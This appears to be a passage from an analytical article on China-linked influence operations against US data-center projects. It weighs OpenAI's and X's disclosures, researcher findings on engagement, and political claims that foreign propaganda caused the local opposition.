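CyberScoop reported that Nimmo complained of an influence operation "using the very AI that it attacks". OpenAI called this ironic and said it could not determine why the operators had chosen American AI. The choice is puzzling because the user in the February case had emphasized open-weights models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, leaving no prompts for a foreign company to read. The user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images.

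But the same user also gave ChatGPT the reports that described those models. The police and the contractors both sent some of their most sensitive documents to OpenAI, so secrecy can't have been their main consideration when they picked an editing tool.

Convenience is a likelier reason for using ChatGPT. It could write the English comment and draw the comic strip in one place, while none of the models that the February user named can draw one. This is only a partial explanation, because other Chinese programs do generate images. The employer also may not have chosen ChatGPT. In OpenAI's October 2025 cases, individuals appeared to be using it on their own rather than through their institutions.

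The operators may also have used Chinese models for other parts of the same work, and OpenAI would not have seen that use. OpenAI's cases therefore can't show whether Chinese operators as a group prefer American models.

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted in June 2025 that malicious users would be running their models locally within a year, and that reports like OpenAI's would then no longer cover them. He was too pessimistic about at least some of them, since Data Center Bandwagon was still using ChatGPT in early 2026 and the Russian operators turned up that October. It is unknown how many others have already switched, because operators who move to local models disappear from OpenAI's records.

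## How many people saw the posts and what that shows

OpenAI found no sign that many real people had reacted to either campaign. Most of the Tech and Tariffs posts it identified had "little or no observable engagement" (likes, replies, reposts and similar reactions). It also had no evidence that the data-center posts had achieved meaningful breakout, which means spreading beyond the operation's own accounts to real people, other platforms or the press. The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates* quotes the company as finding "no authentic engagement". That is slightly stronger than OpenAI's published conclusion that neither campaign appeared to have gained much.

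### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020, when he was director of investigations at the social media analytics company Graphika. *The Breakout Scale* notes that investigators who expose an operation seldom know what its operators hoped to achieve, so they can't easily tell whether it succeeded. They can usually see where its content went, so the scale sorts operations mainly by that.

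| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into the mainstream press |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplified it |
| Six | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or included a call for violence |

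A Category One rating means that the content stayed within one community on one platform, where few outsiders were likely to see it. The rating doesn't prove that nobody changed their mind, because investigators can apply the scale, as Brookings explains, without measuring any change in the behavior of the people targeted.

OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category One. It gave no rating for Data Center Bandwagon in the June report or on the campaign's own page. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated the campaigns "a 1 and 2", so Data Center Bandwagon is presumably the 2.

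OpenAI has not explained why it rated the cluster Category Two. It wrote that the cluster's output appeared on multiple platforms, which would be enough for that rating, but all the posts it showed were from X. It could also have counted two communities on X, since the operators wrote in English for Americans and in Chinese for overseas Chinese. In either case, a Category Two rating need not mean a larger audience than a Category One rating, because posting the same material on a second platform does not guarantee more readers.

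*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale works well for operations meant to go viral but less well for those that don't need wide exposure. Its example is a case Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a commercial operator used fake personas to promote political narratives for clients. Anthropic thought that such operations, which build relationships and work their way into communities, needed a different measure.

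Data Center Bandwagon's operators had some plans of this kind, including the messages to a YouTuber and the patient Facebook personas. If a private message had changed what the YouTuber said on camera, it would have left no likes or reposts to count. A low rating on the Breakout Scale is therefore only weak evidence that these plans failed, although OpenAI has published no evidence that they succeeded.

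### X's August disclosure

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts. According to the statement Fox Business quoted, 200 of them (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate".

X's statement left out most of what a reader would need to judge the campaign's importance. According to TNW, Craig Hale of TechRadar noted that X gave no details of the accounts' ties to China and no figures for engagement or reach, and didn't say what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. Hale's article nevertheless appeared under the headline *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, which went on to describe the accounts as posting "to thousands of followers", although X had published no follower counts.

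DiResta asked whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation. The 0.1% figure seems to support the second possibility, but that depends on how many of the other accounts were active. If nearly all of them were dormant, the 200 could have been a large part of the farm's working accounts. Data centers were a minor theme if the other accounts were actively promoting cryptocurrency or insulting dissidents.

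X claimed only that the posts could manipulate the debate, but some people who passed on its announcement made it sound more alarming. DiResta complained that politicians were already describing 200 accounts within a larger network as 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition to data centers. Alabama Daily News attributed to X the claim that Chinese-affiliated bot farms "are fueling Americans' distrust of data center development". Axios ran a similar headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, although the article called organic opposition "very real".

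X's announcement had 3.2 million views when TNW wrote about it, so the attached screenshots probably gave the operators' cartoons by far their largest audience. Counting those views as breakout would make little sense, because X was presenting the posts as suspected Chinese fakes. Any measure of how widely the images circulated therefore needs to count the operators' own audience separately from views that came through their critics' posts.

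### Linvill's search of suspended accounts

By the next day, Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, had searched for #capacityauction and found 90 posts, all from January. He had also identified at least 59 accounts with zero engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider, calling the episode a "non-story".

According to Axios, X left it unclear whether it would suspend the accounts, but the ones Linvill found in his search were already in an archive of suspended accounts. X seems to have dealt with at least part of what it announced in August months earlier.

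TNW wrote that each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, citing a spreadsheet that Linvill had shared with Business Insider. As it stands, that doesn't match the count of 90 posts from 59 accounts, an average of about 1.5 each. If all 59 had used the hashtag at least twice, the search would have returned at least 118 posts.

Most likely, "two or three" refers to everything an account posted, and 90 only to the posts with the hashtag #capacityauction. The 59 accounts would then have produced between 118 and 177 posts in total, some without the hashtag. Linvill may also have found some of the accounts by other means, or "two or three" may be a loose description of a typical account. TNW had not reviewed the spreadsheet, so its article doesn't explain the discrepancy. The main finding holds either way, since even 177 posts is a tiny number.

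The 59 accounts are about 30% of the 200 that X had announced. Byoviral's *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) lists the headline of Business Insider's story, which said that "many" of the bots had no followers or engagement. "Many" is accurate, but Linvill's findings don't support saying this about all the bots.

A search for one hashtag would miss accounts that used only #datacenters or no hashtag, accounts that X had not suspended, and accounts missing from Clemson's archive. The choice of hashtag may also have biased the result, because a post labeled with a power-industry term is less likely to attract a passing reader than one about family budgets. The accounts that lasted longest are the most likely to have found an audience, and they may have moved on to other subjects and hashtags.

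People read many posts without liking or answering them, so Linvill's remark that no real humans saw these posts is an inference from the lack of reactions and followers. The inference is reasonable for accounts that made only a few posts. X counts views and could check this, but the Washington Free Beacon noted that X had not disclosed how many the posts received.

These accounts did badly even compared with other influence operations. DiResta describes six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections on Twitter. About 84% of their 705,864 tweets received no likes. At that rate, roughly 14 of the 90 data-center posts should have received at least one. Operators often have some accounts amplify others, so a few likes may come from the network itself, but there is no sign that these operators did that.

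The missing accounts matter because a large, mostly ignored operation can still have an occasional hit. In the 2022 figures, the most successful tweet from those networks had 31,303 engagements. Linvill's sample contained no hits, and X has not said whether the other 141 or so accounts had any. OpenAI, which looked at the campaign independently, reported none.

### What wider monitoring found

Graphika had looked for foreign influence on the data-center debate without starting from particular accounts, tracking opposition on Facebook, Bluesky, TikTok and other platforms for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek said in June that it had "not yet seen evidence of organized or scaled influence operations" traceable to a foreign actor, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*.

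Sadek made two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that commented on many social issues and only occasionally mentioned US tech companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages with AI-generated images opposing data centers. The pages' administrators were often in Bangladesh, and Sadek thought the pages might exist only to make money.

Linvill gave NPR a similar answer in June, in a report carried by WNYC: "We haven't found much." He said China controls large numbers of social media bots, but they weren't posting much about data centers, and Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting Chinese ones. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but saw little need for them when so many real people already opposed the projects.

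Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) reports more alarming findings. Between January and June, the company counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media, or about four a day. It also described covert Russian work and AI-generated content farms, and concluded that all this activity could materially disrupt infrastructure projects.

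Most of Alethea's evidence is compatible with Graphika's, because the two companies were counting different things. Sadek was talking about organized influence operations. An article in China Daily carries the newspaper's name, so it is open propaganda, and Alethea's 700 mentions are not evidence either way about hidden accounts. That is also a small number for three countries' state media over six months, and Alethea published no readership figures for it.

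Chinese outlets contributed only about 46 articles with what Alethea considered hostile narratives. These articles contrasted China's success in building computing infrastructure with America's failures, which fits Linvill's observation that Beijing mainly wants to promote its own data centers. One was headlined "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing", but American newspapers were running similar stories. WIRED raised the same objection to a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, which had treated such coverage as evidence of a Chinese campaign.

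The covert Russian work adds to the picture, but its best example comes from Armenia rather than Maryland. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, invented stories about an AI data center in Hrazdan, Armenia. One of them, on a fake TechCrunch site, predicted a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days. Another appeared on an imitation of Gizmodo under the name of a real journalist. These stories show that Russian operators are willing to target a data center with false claims, but they aren't evidence of Russians stirring up an American town. Alethea's American example is Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel that described the construction boom as a burden on ordinary Americans. Alethea didn't say how many Americans read it.

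Alethea and Graphika both noticed the Bangladeshi Facebook pages but interpreted them differently. Alethea thinks the pages add volume to a campaign that foreign states also take part in. Sadek's explanation, that the people running them are after clicks, is simpler and probably better. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) mentions one such page called "Kansas Life". 404 Media found an AI spammer on a page for fans of Alabama's football team retelling the story of two women who refused $26 million for their farm. The women were real but lived in Kentucky, and the spammer probably moved the story to Alabama to get clicks from football fans. Such pages exist because opposition to data centers already has an audience.

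Alethea also included the ChatGPT-made comic strip from Data Center Bandwagon. OpenAI had reported the same case a month earlier, so it shouldn't count as a second Chinese operation. Alethea sells threat intelligence, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. It advises organizations exposed to disputed infrastructure to assume that foreign actors or others may already be targeting the local debate. But it also writes that foreign states "did not create this grievance".

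### From foreign posts to a foreign-made movement

Some officials and investors made much stronger claims. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told Fox Business that foreign-directed propaganda was bombarding "any place that's trying to build data centers" (Fortune, 2026). After X's disclosure, Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that negative sentiment about data centers "started with China". Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, said that foreign psychological operations were dividing Americans and that "it has been working". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, replied "true".

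The posts could have created the opposition only if many Americans saw them and a good number changed their minds as a result. The published evidence shows only that the posts existed. Moskowitz was speaking about several operations, including this one, but the Free Beacon's article quotes no evidence from him that any of them had worked.

The Free Beacon argued more convincingly that the posts on X could be a sign of a larger operation on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Facebook. The operators' own Facebook plan makes this plausible, and researchers can't count posts that nobody has detected. But Graphika had looked at Facebook and TikTok for a year and concluded that Americans were leading the conversation. The possibility of undiscovered posts is a good reason to keep looking, but it doesn't show that the posts caused the opposition.

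Burgum and several investors also made a separate allegation of secret funding. At an event in May, Burgum said that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind Stratos, a planned data center in Utah, claimed to have found two Chinese-backed "cells" in the state: Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. Both organizations denied the claim.

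NPR found in the nonprofit's tax documents that its revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, whereas O'Leary had spoken of millions from the Chinese Communist Party. The 2024 figures can't rule out a payment in 2026, when the dispute over Stratos began in earnest, but O'Leary had offered no evidence of one and didn't answer NPR's requests for comment. Fortune likewise found no concrete evidence from either O'Leary or Burgum. OpenAI's report doesn't cover payments to American activists, so it doesn't support their claims either.

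In early June, before OpenAI published its findings, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief them on Chinese, Russian and Iranian campaigns against American AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* notes that their letter cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future, a right-leaning energy advocacy group. The letter also cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, but that estimate doesn't separate foreign opposition from the rest.

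On the day of OpenAI's report, Senator Tom Cotton asked the acting attorney general to investigate foreign influence "led by the Chinese Communist Party". Cotton assumed more than House members did in their request, since OpenAI had not attributed either campaign to the party's leadership. Still, both requests were reasonable uses of Congress's powers. The FBI can trace payments and obtain records that Graphika and Clemson cannot, and lawmakers could just as easily have learned from a briefing that there was little to find.

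Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded to OpenAI's findings more carefully than most. He said there were "legitimate questions about data centres" and that Americans deserved answers. He accused Chinese state media of openly trying to divide Americans, and "some elements in China" of doing so more covertly, a description that fits a contractor with provincial clients. Moolenaar took the operation seriously enough to promise further investigation, but he did not claim that the posts had worked.

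Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute and a leading proponent of the foreign-influence theory, told the Free Beacon that Beijing was magnifying anger in "what is otherwise an organic opposition movement". His view conflicts with Maguire's claim that the sentiment began in China.

### Polls, protests and the map

By August, the University of Pennsylvania had measured a 12-point rise in local opposition, equivalent to about 32 million American adults. None of the 90 January posts received a like, and to explain the rise, each would have had to persuade more than 300,000 of those adults months after it appeared.

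Other polls asked different questions but also found opposition to data centers. In August, YouGov found that 24% of Americans considered new data centers good for the country and 47% considered them bad. A Heatmap poll in June found that more than half supported a moratorium on building them. Gallup found 71% opposed to local construction in May, but Penn's figure of 61% in August doesn't establish a decline because the two organizations ran separate surveys. Penn's comparison with its own earlier result is a more reliable measure of change.

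The geography also fits the theory poorly. The news stories that Linvill's accounts linked to were largely about PJM's auction, which affects 13 states and the District of Columbia. By July, TNW had reported protests in 42 states, so at least 29 of them were outside PJM's region. Texans' electricity bills don't depend on PJM's capacity price, so a cartoon about that price would have given them little reason to oppose a data center in Texas.

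Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, froze data-center construction in August. He agreed on Fox News that China was trying to influence the debate, but said its efforts had nothing to do with his decision, which he attributed to listening to constituents. Politicians rarely admit that foreign propaganda influenced them, so this denial is weak evidence by itself. But Abbott also gave a practical reason, saying the proposed projects would need five times as much power as Texas could supply. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that something Abbott and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, agree on is "probably not a Chinese psyop".

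Opponents of data centers have also shown up in person at local council meetings. Axios noted that videos of them arriving in droves are easy to find on social media, and TNW reported in August that the number of moratoriums had passed 500. Because fake accounts can inflate a cause's apparent support on X but not attendance at a meeting, the turnout is good evidence that real people oppose data centers, though it doesn't show what they had read beforehand.

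DiResta says that in such cases "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". She compares the current accusations with how some on the left blamed "Russian bots" for views they disliked after 2016. She still thinks failed operations are worth disrupting, because a network that nobody removes may build up credibility. An account with no followers in January might have had 5,000 by November.

### Companies with a stake in the answer

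OpenAI and X both gain if Americans associate opposition to data centers with China. OpenAI needs data centers to train and run its models, and CyberScoop called the company "not a neutral party". Elon Musk owns X, and his AI businesses also depend on data centers. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese data-center propaganda came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in construction. He recommended treating such research with some skepticism.

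In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted that OpenAI's findings would fuel Republican and pro-AI claims of foreign meddling. Gizmodo called the findings a "considerable boon" to Republicans who blamed foreigners for the backlash, and said developers could use them to present building more data centers as a patriotic duty.

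The best defense of OpenAI is that it reported the operation's failure itself. A company that wanted to discredit its opponents could have published the cartoons and the Chinese prompts and let readers guess how many people saw the posts. OpenAI instead wrote that the posts had hardly any effect, and Nimmo told reporters that people on both sides held their views sincerely. These admissions are more believable because they weaken the story that would have helped the company most. Linvill, who doesn't share OpenAI's interest in building data centers, then found the same lack of engagement in separate data.

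But the reply covers only impact. OpenAI's interests could still have affected which operation it chose to publicize, and it gave two small failures their own report, with a title about attacks on "AI debates in the US". A reader who saw only the title or the headlines might overestimate the threat, even though the report's claims about reach were all modest. OpenAI's admission that the operations failed also doesn't verify the attribution to a Chinese contractor.

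X has less of a defense. It called the debate legitimate but published no reach figures, so Linvill had to find out how small the audience was. On 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought it, the company, then still called Twitter, gave outside researchers the posts from the six midterm networks, and DiResta's group and the Atlantic Council published their analysis within a week. If X released the posts and view counts of its 200 accounts in the same way, researchers could check whether any of them reached more people than the 59 that Linvill identified.
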